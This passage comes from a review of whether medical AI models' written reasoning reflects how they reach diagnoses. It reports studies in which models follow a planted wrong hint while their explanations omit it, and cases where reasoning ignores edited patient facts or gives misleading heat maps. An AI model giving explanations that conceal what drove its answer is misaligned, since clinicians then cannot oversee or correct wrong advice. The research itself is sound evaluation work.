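A planted hint avoids much of this difficulty, because the experimenter can see that the answer changed when the hint appeared. Afolabi and colleagues added a line to the same 100 questions that named one option as the correct answer. When the hint was right, accuracy rose to 99 or 100%. These are the results when it was wrong:

| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
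|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a hint | 91% | 89% | 87% |
| Accuracy with a wrong hint | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Answers that followed the wrong hint | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Explanations that mentioned it | 0% | 51% | 0% |

The models' compliance is not very surprising, since the line presented the answer as a fact and developers train these models to follow their users. The missing acknowledgement is more troubling, because a physician who read one of these explanations without the prompt would find a medical argument for a wrong answer and no sign of where the answer came from. Claude's explanations mentioned the wrong hint about half the time, but Claude followed the hint in 80% of cases whether or not the explanation mentioned it.

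Afolabi and colleagues tested a subtler influence by showing the models three solved examples in which the correct answer was always option B, followed by a question with a different correct option. The models chose B in only 1 or 2% of these questions. None of their explanations mentioned the pattern, but it had hardly any influence, so there was little to mention. Older models were more susceptible. Barez and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which a similar pattern lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36%, and the explanations did not mention it either.

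Five physicians and ten laypeople rated three models' answers to 30 patient questions from the internet forum r/AskDocs. The physicians gave the models almost identical average scores for logical consistency, between 4.0 and 4.1 out of 5, but their scores for medical accuracy ranged from 3.5 for Gemini to 4.0 for ChatGPT, so an answer can apparently be consistent without being accurate. Laypeople tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete. The ratings were only modestly reliable, with an intraclass correlation of 0.49 for the physicians' averaged scores. Afolabi and colleagues describe the physicians' scores as measures of faithfulness, but the physicians could judge only the text, so their scores measure plausibility.

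### Is an explanation unfaithful if it omits the hint?

A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought alone is not enough to explain the answer. They require that its steps affect the conclusion, that the conclusion depends on them, that the chain includes every critical cause, and that its reasoning is sound. An explanation that omits a decisive hint fails the third requirement. They cite earlier work in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints in about 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%.

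Barez and colleagues also think the problem comes partly from the models' architecture. A language model computes many things in parallel, but a text can describe only one line of thought at a time, so it will usually leave out other influences on the answer. Medical researchers often overlook this. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and they checked the medical ones by hand. In 14 of the 35 medical papers, a central claim depended on the chain of thought describing how the model works.

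Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that hint tests confuse unfaithfulness with incompleteness. They first reproduced the usual result with three small models, whose explanations left out the hint at least 80% of the time when it changed the answer. They then replaced the reasoning in these explanations with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings and 60% in one, so the text had contributed to those answers even though it never mentioned the hint. According to a further analysis, part of the hint's effect can pass through the text. For instance, a letter suggesting indigestion might lead a model to first discuss the patient's meals, and this discussion might then lead it to diagnose indigestion.

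Zaman and Srivastava also generated many explanations for the same question. For one of the models and a hint attributed to a Stanford professor, the probability that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned the hint was close to 0.9. They take this as a sign that the models often leave the hint out for brevity. But a doctor normally sees one explanation. If every explanation has the same chance *q* of mentioning the hint, then

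$$1-(1-q)^{16} = 0.9 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx 0.13$$

and the doctor would find the hint in about one explanation in eight. (The chance for a single explanation is somewhat higher if it varies from question to question.) The other two models stayed below 0.5 even with 16 attempts, and for hints hidden in formatting or metadata, more attempts hardly helped.

The reply does rebut a sweeping reading of the hint experiments, because ChatGPT-5's failure to mention the hints doesn't prove that the rest of its reasoning had no effect on its answers. For a clinician, though, an incomplete trace can do as much damage as an unfaithful one. If a trace discusses the troponin level at length but omits the referral letter that changed the diagnosis, the doctor can't discount the letter's influence.

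The number of omissions counted also depends on the method used. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) used three methods to classify 10,276 reasoning traces from 12 open models, all of which had switched to a hinted wrong answer. Using a list of word patterns, he found an acknowledgement of the hint in 74.4% of the traces. This rose to 82.6% when a panel of three language models also checked the unmatched traces. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each trace treated the hint as a reason for the answer, it accepted 69.7%.

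The gap was widest for hints that appealed to somebody's opinion, where the panel method counted 97.3% of traces as faithful and Claude counted 53.9%. Many of these traces apparently mentioned the opinion without presenting it as a reason. The choice of method also changed how the models ranked, and Qwen3.5-27B fell from first place to seventh.

Afolabi and colleagues also used word patterns, such as "based on the hint", to detect acknowledgements. A stricter or more lenient judge could change the 51% for Claude. The zeros for ChatGPT and Gemini are probably more robust, because the patterns matched none of 200 explanations and manual checks of a sample agreed with that result. A better detector is therefore unlikely to find acknowledgements in most of the explanations.

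### Changing the facts and damaging the text

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, carried out a much larger set of tests. They tested 14 models on 200 questions from each of four medical collections and wrote 30 editing rules, 17 for the reasoning text and 13 for the question. Their main measure, the chain-decoupling rate, uses edits that change the patient's age or sex, negate a finding ("reports fever" becomes "does not report fever") or reverse its severity. It is the share of these edits after which the new reasoning does not register the change and the answer stays the same:

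$$\text{CDR} = P(\text{reasoning does not register the edit and answer does not change})$$

In one example, Xu and colleagues changed a question about preventing acute mountain sickness to one about chronic mountain sickness. The model Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about acute mountain sickness and gave the same answer.

Over 10,615 edits, the results were as follows:

| | Answer stays the same | Answer changes |
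|---|---|---|
| Reasoning registers the edit | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning does not register it | **72.9%** | 16.6% |

The word-matching rule behind this table is crude, but a language model that judged the meaning of the text gave almost the same rate, 74.3%. Rates for individual models ranged from 26% to 96%.

The 72.9% is weaker evidence of a problem than it first appears. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and judged the original answer still at least defensible in 98.5% of them. Keeping the answer was therefore usually reasonable, and the only sign of a problem is that the text did not mention the change. But a good answer to "Which drug treats this infection?" may not need to mention that the patient is now 75. The model could have processed the new age and treated it as irrelevant. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and rely on their other tests to rule it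 out.

A different part of the table provides better evidence of unfaithfulness. These models produce the same output for the same input, so when the answer changed, the edit had evidently influenced it. The answer changed in 19.5% of cases, and in 85% of those (16.6 percentage points) the reasoning did not reflect the edit. The edits involved ordinary clinical details rather than planted hints, so the figure is closer to what a doctor would face. The two clinicians assessed 75 of the changed answers and agreed that ten were harmful, including one in which a patient with signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, was reclassified as non-urgent after a change of age or sex.

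For the corruption test, Xu and colleagues removed the answer from the model's original output, damaged the reasoning and let the model continue. They damaged the reasoning by cutting it off halfway, deleting a step, altering a number, inserting an irrelevant remark or swapping two neighbouring steps. The median change in accuracy across the 14 models was about zero, and 11 of them changed by no more than 1.6 points. Xu and colleagues call the reasoning "decorative" because they infer that it does not drive the answer.

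However, the edits were fairly mild. None of them reversed a medical claim, such as turning a high troponin level into a normal one. The rule for altering numbers, as printed, can pick any number in the text, including the 2 in "Step 2". A model whose text breaks off halfway can write the missing steps again, because it still has the question. Its ability to do this doesn't show that it wasn't reasoning when it first wrote them.

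Barez and colleagues discuss another weakness of the method. The model has to continue from edited text that it would probably never have written, which may change its behaviour for reasons unrelated to the content of the missing step. The experiment shows how the model handles edited text, but its original computation may have worked differently.

In the last test, nine open models answered the questions without writing any reasoning. The median difference in accuracy was 0.4 points in favour of answering directly, so the reasoning was unnecessary for most of these models on these questions. But Llama-3.1-8B was 12.1 points less accurate when it reasoned first, which means that the reasoning, or the instruction to write it, changed at least 12% of its answers.

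There is less evidence for commercial models. Xu and colleagues included GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, but stored only the letter of each answer to the edited questions, so they could not calculate a chain-decoupling rate for these models. They also did not test them without reasoning. The 72.9% figure therefore applies only to the 11 open models, which have at most 14 billion parameters each. Xu and colleagues did run the corruption test on the commercial models, and accuracy changed by at most 0.6 points. They describe this result only as consistent with the pattern in the open models.

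Zheng and colleagues built Deep-DxSearch from Qwen2.5-14B, one of the open models. Qwen2.5-14B had a chain-decoupling rate of 72.1%, and damaging its reasoning lowered its accuracy by 1.2 points. This gives some reason to doubt that Deep-DxSearch's written reasoning produces its diagnoses, but not a strong one, because the agent has had further training and does a different task.

How much the written reasoning contributes to the diagnosis may depend heavily on the task. An exam question gives all the findings and a short list of options, and a model can often recall the answer in a single step. An open case has no list of options and may take many steps, some of which depend on the results of earlier ones. Barez and colleagues discuss the view that written reasoning is more likely to be a necessary part of the computation when a task is too hard to solve without it. If so, exam questions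 understate how much reasoning contributes in a difficult case. They could also overstate it, if an agent working on an open case settles on a disease at the first visit and uses the remaining steps to justify it.

### What an agent's log adds

An agent that uses tools leaves better evidence than a model that only writes. When Deep-DxSearch submits a list of symptoms to its database, the results become part of the text the agent continues from. If the software logs the query and the results correctly, a reader can check whether one produced the other without a perturbation test.

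The log doesn't show why the agent narrowed its query in the leukaemia case, and any reason the agent gave would be open to all the doubts above. The agent may have recognised a medical pattern, or it may simply have learned in training that short queries earn higher rewards.

The log also doesn't show whether the results affected the diagnosis, which was unclear in the leukaemia case too. Zheng and colleagues' ablations are good evidence that the patient records are useful overall, but an average can't show whether the records determined a particular patient's diagnosis.

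### Replacing the retrieved records

A more direct experiment would replace the retrieved records with those of other patients and see whether the diagnosis follows. It could work like this:

1. Run the agent on a case and save everything up to the point at which the records arrive.
2. Replace all the records with real ones from patients who have similar symptoms but a different disease, in the same format.
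3. Let the agent continue, and repeat this several times, because it samples its actions.
4. Do the same with the original records, and with records of other patients who have the original disease.

For the leukaemia patient, the replacements could be records of heavy drinkers with low platelets, high blood pressure and an irregular heart rhythm. Replacing all the records at once matters because a single remaining leukaemia record might be enough to preserve the diagnosis. The experiment also avoids much of the trouble with edited reasoning, because the agent doesn't write the records and normally receives them from outside.

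The simplest measure would be a follow rate, the increase in how often the agent names the planted disease first:

$$F = P(\text{planted disease} \mid \text{replaced records}) - P(\text{planted disease} \mid \text{original records})$$

If the agent named the planted disease in 45% of runs with the replaced records and in 5% with the original ones, *F* would be 40 percentage points. Comparing the diagnosis with the trace would then show whether the trace is a reliable guide to the influence of the records:

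| Diagnosis | Trace | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Moves to the planted disease | Cites the new records | The records influenced the diagnosis and the trace reports it |
| Moves to the planted disease | Cites only the patient's own findings | The records influenced the diagnosis and the trace omits it |
| Stays the same | Explains why the new records do not fit | The agent may have considered the records and rejected them |
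| Stays the same | Cites the new records as support | The citation probably had nothing to do with the diagnosis |

A high follow rate is not always good. If the patient's findings rule out the planted disease, the agent should keep its diagnosis, because an agent that changed it would be dangerously easy to mislead. The experiment therefore needs some replacements that fit the patient's findings and some that clearly don't.

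Neither Afolabi and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues ran this experiment, because their models retrieved nothing. Zheng and colleagues came closer by testing irrelevant documents, but they measured accuracy and did not report whether the diagnosis moved towards the diseases in those documents. In their review, revised in October 2026, Jiang and colleagues identify Afolabi and colleagues' study as the only clinical one that removes reasoning steps to see whether the answer changes. They do not claim the review is exhaustive, and Xu and colleagues' audit arguably belongs in the same category, so someone may have tried replacing the records on another agent.

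## Can the policy be read from the model itself?

Researchers who have a model's parameters can go beyond perturbation tests and examine the computation between its input and its answer. Alternatively, they can use a policy simple enough to read directly. Neither approach relies on the model's own explanation of its reasoning.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token in a text. When the model reads about the man with chest pain, these numbers presumably carry information about his heart, but no single number stands for "heart attack", and each one helps represent many unrelated concepts.

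A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that breaks activations down into recurring patterns, called features. Researchers record the activations **x** at one layer while the model processes a large body of text. An encoder converts each **x** into a much longer list with one number *f<sub>i</sub>* per feature, most of them zero. A decoder then tries to rebuild the activations from the few active features:

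$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here **d**<sub>i</sub> is the pattern of activations that belongs to feature *i*, and **b** is a constant. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimize

$$L = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,S(\mathbf{f})$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty for using many features. Suppose *S* counts the active features and λ is 0.1. Five features with an error of 0.9 give a total of 1.4, while twenty features with an error of 0.2 give 2.2, so training favours the five. *PSF-Med* (2026) applied an autoencoder to the medical model MedGemma, and about 77 of some 16,000 features were active per token.

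The features have no names at first, so researchers collect passages in which a feature is active and usually have a language model propose a description. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) presents a feature that is active in passages about heterophile antibodies and the Paul Bunnell test, which detects them. Its description is "infectious mononucleosis" (glandular fever).

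### Features that correlate with medical concepts

O'Neill and colleagues trained autoencoders on activations from Gemma 2, an open language model, using about 195,000 medical questions and answers. Their autoencoders explained 15 to 20% more of the variation in the activations than general-purpose ones did. The general-purpose features they list for comparison include one for the word "often" and one for "a" and "an". Some advantage was to be expected because they evaluated the features on the same collection they had used for training, most of which came from a single set of entrance exam questions.

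They checked each description by having a language model use it to predict which passages would activate the feature. The mononucleosis feature got a perfect score. Another feature in the same table scored 0.97 out of 1, and it responds to heart valve prolapse and uterine prolapse. These conditions have little in common except the letters "lapse", which is also the feature's name. A high score therefore shows that the description predicts when the feature activates, but the feature may still be tracking spelling.

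Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAE*, analysed MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and their reports. They measured how strongly each feature correlated with each finding in a labelled set of X-rays, and used entropy to measure how widely these correlations spread over the findings. The average entropy fell from 2.38 bits for MedCLIP's original numbers to 2.25 for the autoencoder's features. An entropy of *H* bits corresponds to an even spread over 2<sup>*H*</sup> findings, so this is a drop from about 5.2 findings per feature to 4.8, still far from one concept each.

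MedGemma then named the features and tried to recognize, from the name alone, which images activated them. It reached at least 70% accuracy (guessing would give 50%) for 21 distinct descriptions, compared with two for the original numbers. The autoencoder had 16 times as many features, which may explain part of the difference, although its accuracies were also better distributed. One of the 21 descriptions combines a collapsed lung with "multiple lines/tubes in place". Doctors often insert a tube after diagnosing a collapsed lung, so this feature may respond partly to the treatment.

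Neither study reports an experiment in which changing a feature changed a diagnosis. O'Neill and colleagues mention such experiments in their discussion but give no results. Without such results, we can't tell whether a feature affects the model's answer, even if it tracks a disease perfectly.

### Changing a feature to see whether the answer changes

Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, ran this kind of experiment on 11 open models from the Qwen and Gemma families. They used 8,617 hospital discharge summaries, each labelled with one of 17 broad disease groups, such as circulatory or digestive diseases. These groups are the chapters of ICD-9, a standard classification of diagnoses.

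They first looked for features that distinguish the notes of one chapter from the rest. The best single features reached an AUC of 0.80 to 0.92 in the Qwen models and 0.70 to 0.90 in the Gemma models. (The AUC is the probability that a feature is more active in a random note from the chapter than in a random note from outside it, so 0.5 is chance.) For each chapter *C*, they then combined the features into one direction:

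$$\mathbf{v}_C = \sum_i \big(\bar f_i^{\,C} - \bar f_i^{\,\text{other}}\big)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The bars denote averages over notes inside and outside the chapter. Finally, they asked each model to choose the right chapter from a lettered list, added the direction for the correct chapter to its activations, and measured the change in the probability of the correct letter. As a control, they added random directions of the same size. These are six of the 11 models:

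| Model | Probability before | Change with the correct chapter | Change with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 42.2% | +6.9 points | −2.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 58.1% | +4.1 | −1.7 |
| MedGemma-27B | 49.6% | +1.9 | −0.6 |
| MedGemma-4B | 48.3% | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B, instruction-tuned | 55.3% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B, pretrained | 32.1% | +0.2 | −3.2 |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that the models in both families causally use these concepts. The evidence is good for Qwen but much weaker for Gemma. For the two large Gemma-3 models, the confidence intervals include zero, and in MedGemma-4B random directions helped slightly more than the correct one. The reported chapter-specific effect of 3.3 points for the pretrained Gemma-3-27B comes almost entirely from the harm that random directions did.

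The study also shows that a model's activations can correlate with the chapters without having much effect on its answers. In one Qwen model, two sets of layers distinguished the chapters about equally well, but varying the strength of the added direction moved the probability of the correct answer by 28 points in one set and by only 2 in the other. II-Medical-8B, a medical model, is an even clearer example. It separated the chapters internally better than any other model in the study, yet it gave the same letter for about 98% of the notes.

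In a further experiment, three models wrote a diagnosis in their own words while the direction for the correct chapter remained active. This increased the number of diagnoses in the correct chapter by 1.1 to 2.3 per hundred. The effect is small but relevant to diagnosis, because the models had no list to choose from.

There are several reasons not to read too much into these results:

- The discharge summaries included the section that states the diagnosis. The task was therefore closer to filing a known diagnosis than to making one.
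- The printed list of options pairs 11 of the 17 chapter names with the wrong code ranges. A heart attack has the code 410, which the list places under sense organs. If the models saw the list in this form, they had two defensible letters for such a patient.
- A chapter is much broader than a diagnosis. A heart attack and a blood clot in the lung are both circulatory diseases, so this method would not distinguish them.
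- Adding a direction shows that it can influence the answer. Whether the original answer depended on it is a question for the reverse experiment, in which researchers remove the feature and see whether the diagnosis changes.

Even removal can mislead when the model has two sufficient grounds for its answer, as with the abnormal ECG and the high troponin level.

### How far can the features be trusted?

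A feature's name usually describes what activates it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, compared what activates each feature with how changing the feature affects the model's output. The two did not match for 70.7% of the features that had reliable descriptions of both. For example, a feature that responds to troponin results might mainly make the model more likely to write a list of drugs.

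The features also depend on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and text, changing only the random starting values. Autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of them. They therefore regard an autoencoder's features as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a list of the concepts the model uses. A hospital that repeated an analysis might not find the mononucleosis feature again.

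Vaidyanathan and colleagues addressed this problem by training a new autoencoder for one model. Its chapter directions closely resembled the earlier ones (average cosine 0.835), but this doesn't show that the features were the same. An autoencoder that reconstructs activations well will produce a **v**<sub>C</sub> close to the difference between the average activations inside and outside the chapter, whichever features it has learned.

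Autoencoders also tend to split a broad concept into narrow ones, a problem that *Glyph* (2026) tries to correct for clinical data, and they leave part of the activations unexplained. O'Neill and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with an autoencoder's reconstruction of them. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power, so the part the autoencoder missed was important for prediction.

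### What about an agent?

These medical studies examined models that respond to a text or an image. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) takes the method some way towards longer reasoning by analysing written solutions to maths problems one step at a time. But no study applying the method to a multi-step diagnostic agent has been found so far.

Such a study could fill gaps in an agent's log. In the leukaemia case, the log doesn't show whether Deep-DxSearch had already identified leukaemia as a possible diagnosis when it cut its query down to three findings. Its developers could look for a leukaemia feature in the activations just before that query. If they found one, they could suppress it, let the agent continue, and check whether it still wrote the same query. Repeating this at every step would show when the feature first appears and whether it influences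 the searches, the decision to stop, or only the final answer.

### A policy that doctors can read

Other researchers use a simple model from the start, so they don't have to decode a complicated one. *Explaining by Imitating* (Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues, 2023; first presented in 2021) describes one such method, Interpole, which models how clinicians decide whether to order an MRI scan for a patient who may be developing Alzheimer's disease. Interpole is not itself a diagnostic agent, because it models the clinicians' policy for ordering scans.

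Interpole represents the clinician's belief as three probabilities, for normal functioning, mild cognitive impairment and dementia. After an action *a* and a result *z*, it updates the belief *b*:

$$b_{t+1}(s') \propto \sum_s b_t(s)\,T(s' \mid s, a)\,O(z \mid a, s')$$

*T* is the probability that the patient's state changes from *s* to *s'* between visits, and *O* is the probability of the result in the new state. Both describe what the clinician seems to assume, which may be wrong.

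Suppose the belief is 50% normal, 40% impaired and 10% dementia, and the patient's state doesn't change between visits. A scan shows a small hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. If the clinician thinks this result has a probability of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 in the three states, multiplying these by the starting belief gives 0.10, 0.20 and 0.08. Dividing each product by their sum gives a new belief of 26%, 53% and 21%.

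Each action has a reference point μ<sub>a</sub> among the possible beliefs, and the clinician is most likely to choose the action whose point is nearest:

$$\pi(a \mid b) = \frac{e^{-\eta \lVert b - \mu_a \rVert^2}}{\sum_{a'} e^{-\eta \lVert b - \mu_{a'} \rVert^2}}$$

The number η determines how sharply the choice changes at the boundary between two actions. If the point for ordering a scan is (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), the point for not ordering one is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), and η is 5, the update raises the probability of another scan from 55% to 91%. A doctor can follow every step of this calculation and object to any of the numbers.

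Hüyük and colleagues fitted Interpole to the records of 1,737 patients in a long-running Alzheimer's study. For 6.5% of the patients, deterioration became almost certain immediately after a late scan, which suggests that an earlier scan could have revealed it. The researchers also estimated that 19% of the scans may have been unnecessary. All nine clinicians they surveyed preferred a plot of the changing belief to the raw record of tests and results.

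These conclusions depend on how well Interpole fits the data. It predicted the scans about as well as an uninterpretable neural network, with an AUC of 0.60 against 0.61. Making the model readable therefore barely reduced its performance, but neither model was much better than chance. Some scans may also have followed the research study's schedule instead of a doctor's judgement. In simulations where the true beliefs were known, Interpole recovered those of a doctor who overestimated a test, but nobody can check the beliefs it inferred for the real clinicians.

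The simple form also rules out some sensible behaviour. According to *POETREE* (2022), which fitted decision trees to the same data, Interpole cannot represent doctors who order fewer scans after confirming the diagnosis.

### Choosing cases that show a disagreement

A readable model of current practice can also help to select case studies. Matsson and Johansson (2021), in *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning*, applied this idea to sepsis treatment. They wanted to compare a proposed policy with what physicians had done, using only old records. The usual method gives each patient's outcome the weight

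$$w = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid h_t)}{\hat\mu(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

where π is the proposed policy, μ̂ is the estimated policy of the physicians, and *h<sub>t</sub>* is the history before action *a<sub>t</sub>*. Patients count for more if their treatment fits the proposed policy but was unusual for the physicians.

To show how this can go wrong, they evaluated a policy of never giving drugs, and it scored higher than the physicians. Under this policy, every patient who received a drug has a weight of zero, so the estimate depends entirely on untreated patients, many of whom were probably less ill. The weights can correct for that only if physicians also left some very ill patients untreated.

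Matsson and Johansson therefore had an algorithm select ten prototypes, real patients who represent the different situations in which physicians make decisions. The model predicts a physician's action from a new patient's similarity to the prototypes. For each prototype, a doctor can then compare what physicians usually do with what the proposed policy would do. One prototype patient received aggressive treatment. If a doctor sees that the policy would have given this patient no treatment, the doctor will know not to trust the policy's score. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Modeling, Evaluating, and Refining Clinical Decision-Making*, Matsson (2025) recommends prototypes as a general tool for finding where a new policy differs from current practice.

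The developers of a diagnostic agent could let the algorithm choose ten patients who represent how doctors investigate chest pain, run the agent on all ten, and publish every trajectory. This would prevent them from picking only the cases that went well, and readers would see where the agent orders different tests than the doctors do. A difference would not necessarily be the agent's mistake, since the doctors may be wrong. Ten prototypes would mostly cover common situations, so a patient with a rare disease might not resemble any of them.

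### When a simple model stands in for a complex one

Researchers could fit a method like Interpole to an AI agent's trajectories. The result would be a surrogate, a simple model that imitates a complex one. Its fidelity is the share of cases in which the two models agree, but an overall figure can hide a serious problem.

Suppose a surrogate agrees with an agent on 95% of 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have an unusual illness. The surrogate could agree on all 950 ordinary patients and on none of the unusual ones. In general, if the overall fidelity is *F* and a group makes up a share *u* of the patients, the fidelity within that group can be as low as

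$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{F - (1-u)}{u}\right)$$

| Share of unusual patients | Lowest possible agreement on them, with 95% overall |
|---|---|
| 20% | 75% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 5% or less | 0% |

A doctor would most want an explanation when the patient is unusual, so researchers should report fidelity separately for rare diseases, atypical symptoms, and cases the agent gets wrong. Even if the surrogate and the agent agreed on every answer, that would not prove that they reach their answers in the same way.

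In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made this weakness part of a broader argument that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black-box ones. An explanation that always agreed with the black box could replace it, but one that sometimes disagrees is wrong about some patients, and the doctor doesn't know which. Rudin also disputed the common belief that interpretable models have to be less accurate, especially where the data consist of well-defined variables such as age and laboratory values.

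Some of the evidence from medicine supports her. Interpole matched a neural network, and Matsson reports that interpretable models with a few well-chosen summaries of the patient's history performed about as well as black-box models across four clinical decision tasks. For the man with chest pain, doctors can already use the HEART score, which adds up points for history, ECG, age, risk factors and troponin.

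The main reply is that no interpretable model seems to come close to language models at diagnosing thousands of diseases from free text. Interpole tracks three states, whereas the Deep-DxSearch library covers 16,371 diseases. A full table of transitions between those diseases would need about 268 million numbers for each action. Most diseases don't turn into one another, so developers could leave out much of the table, but they would still need something to convert a doctor's notes into well-defined findings, which at present is usually a language model. The reply is convincing for an open-ended search for a rare disease, but much less so for a narrow decision such as whether chest pain needs urgent investigation.

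Developers could also combine the two. A language model would narrow thousands of diseases to five, and an explicit belief over those five would determine the next test and the final ranking. A doctor could check every number in the second stage, but would not know why the language model had left a disease off the list.

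## Does seeing the reasoning help clinicians catch wrong advice?

Reasoning that a doctor can check protects the patient only if the doctor checks it and rejects the diagnosis when the reasoning proves wrong. To test whether doctors do this, researchers give them advice that is sometimes wrong and record their conclusions. Here, over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. These definitions ignore what the doctor first thought because most of the experiments below did not record it.

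Over-reliance on a machine often comes from automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, says researchers first described the bias in aviation. The review says it is plausible that language models make the bias worse, because fluent text can sound more confident than its content justifies, but it found no study that had tested this directly.

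### How an explanation can raise accuracy and let more errors through

Suppose an agent is right in 70% of cases, and clinicians who reject its advice reach the right diagnosis half the time. Without an explanation, they accept 70% of its right advice and 40% of its wrong advice. A persuasive explanation raises these figures to 90% and 80%:

| Share of all cases | Without explanation | With persuasive explanation |
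|---|---|---|
| Clinician accepts right advice | 49.0% | 63.0% |
| Clinician rejects the advice and is right | 19.5% | 6.5% |
| Clinician rejects the advice and is wrong | 19.5% | 6.5% |
| Clinician accepts wrong advice | **12.0%** | **24.0%** |
| Accuracy | 68.5% | 69.5% |

With the explanation, the clinicians' accuracy rises by one point, but they catch only one in five of the agent's wrong diagnoses, down from three in five. A trial that reported only accuracy would make the explanation look like a small success. Most of the clinicians' remaining mistakes come from the agent, so a colleague who consults the same agent may well repeat them.

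Let *p* be the share of cases in which the advice is right, *a* and *b* the shares of right and wrong advice that clinicians accept, and *r* the chance that a clinician who rejects the advice is right. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = pa + r\,\big[p(1-a) + (1-p)(1-b)\big], \qquad \text{accepted errors} = (1-p)\,b$$

and an explanation that changes *a* and *b* changes accuracy by

$$p(1-r)\,\Delta a - (1-p)\,r\,\Delta b$$

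In the example, this is 0.07 − 0.06 = 0.01. If an explanation increases the acceptance of right and wrong advice by the same amount, accuracy rises whenever *p* is greater than *r*. An explanation can therefore make clinicians who are less accurate than the agent more accurate just by getting them to accept more of its advice, even if it doesn't help them recognize any errors. With an agent like TrustMed-RL, which was right in 37.1% of its difficult cases, the same increase in acceptance would make these clinicians less accurate.

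A clinician who accepted all the advice without reading it would be right in 70% of cases, slightly above the figure in either column of the table. A clinician who accepted all the right advice and rejected all the wrong advice would be right in 85%. Explanations can add those 15 points only if they help clinicians tell right advice from wrong.

### Heat maps that gave the error away

In the largest of these experiments, reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, with test results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They assessed two patients without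 AI, three with a standard model's predictions and three with predictions from a deliberately biased model. About half of the participants also saw a heat map, which highlighted the areas of the X-ray on which the model based its prediction.

Without AI, their accuracy was 73.0%. With it, the results were as follows:

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% | 77.4% |
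| Biased | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, and the heat maps recovered about two of those points, which was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the recovery runs from −2.7 to +7.2 points, so the heat maps might have done slight harm or might have undone more than half of the damage, but the trial rules out that they undid all of it.

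Some of these heat maps should have been easy to distrust. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) describes a model biased towards diagnosing heart failure in overweight patients. Another model had learned to predict age, and Jabbour and colleagues presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows an example of its heat maps, which highlights the patient's collar bones, chest bones and vertebrae, although pneumonia is a disease of the lungs. Some clinicians still wrongly diagnosed this patient with pneumonia.

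The heat map seems to have been a fairly faithful explanation, since it pointed to the bones, whose density changes with age. It also made no medical sense, so a reader who took it seriously had good reason to reject the advice. Part of the problem may be that clinicians did not know what such an image could reveal. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two thirds of the participants did not know an AI model could be systematically biased.

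Heat maps may also add little when nobody has tampered with the model. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right in 82.5% of cases when working alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with a heat map as well. The improvement from adding the heat map was not statistically significant, even though the neurosurgeons were by then looking at each scan for the third time.

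### Planted errors and trained physicians

Training should help clinicians catch wrong advice if ignorance is the main reason they miss it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, describes a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of instruction on language models, including how to evaluate the models' output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or conventional sources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

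Blinded reviewers scored the physicians' differential diagnosis, their evidence for and against it, and the next steps they proposed. Physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given some flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group.

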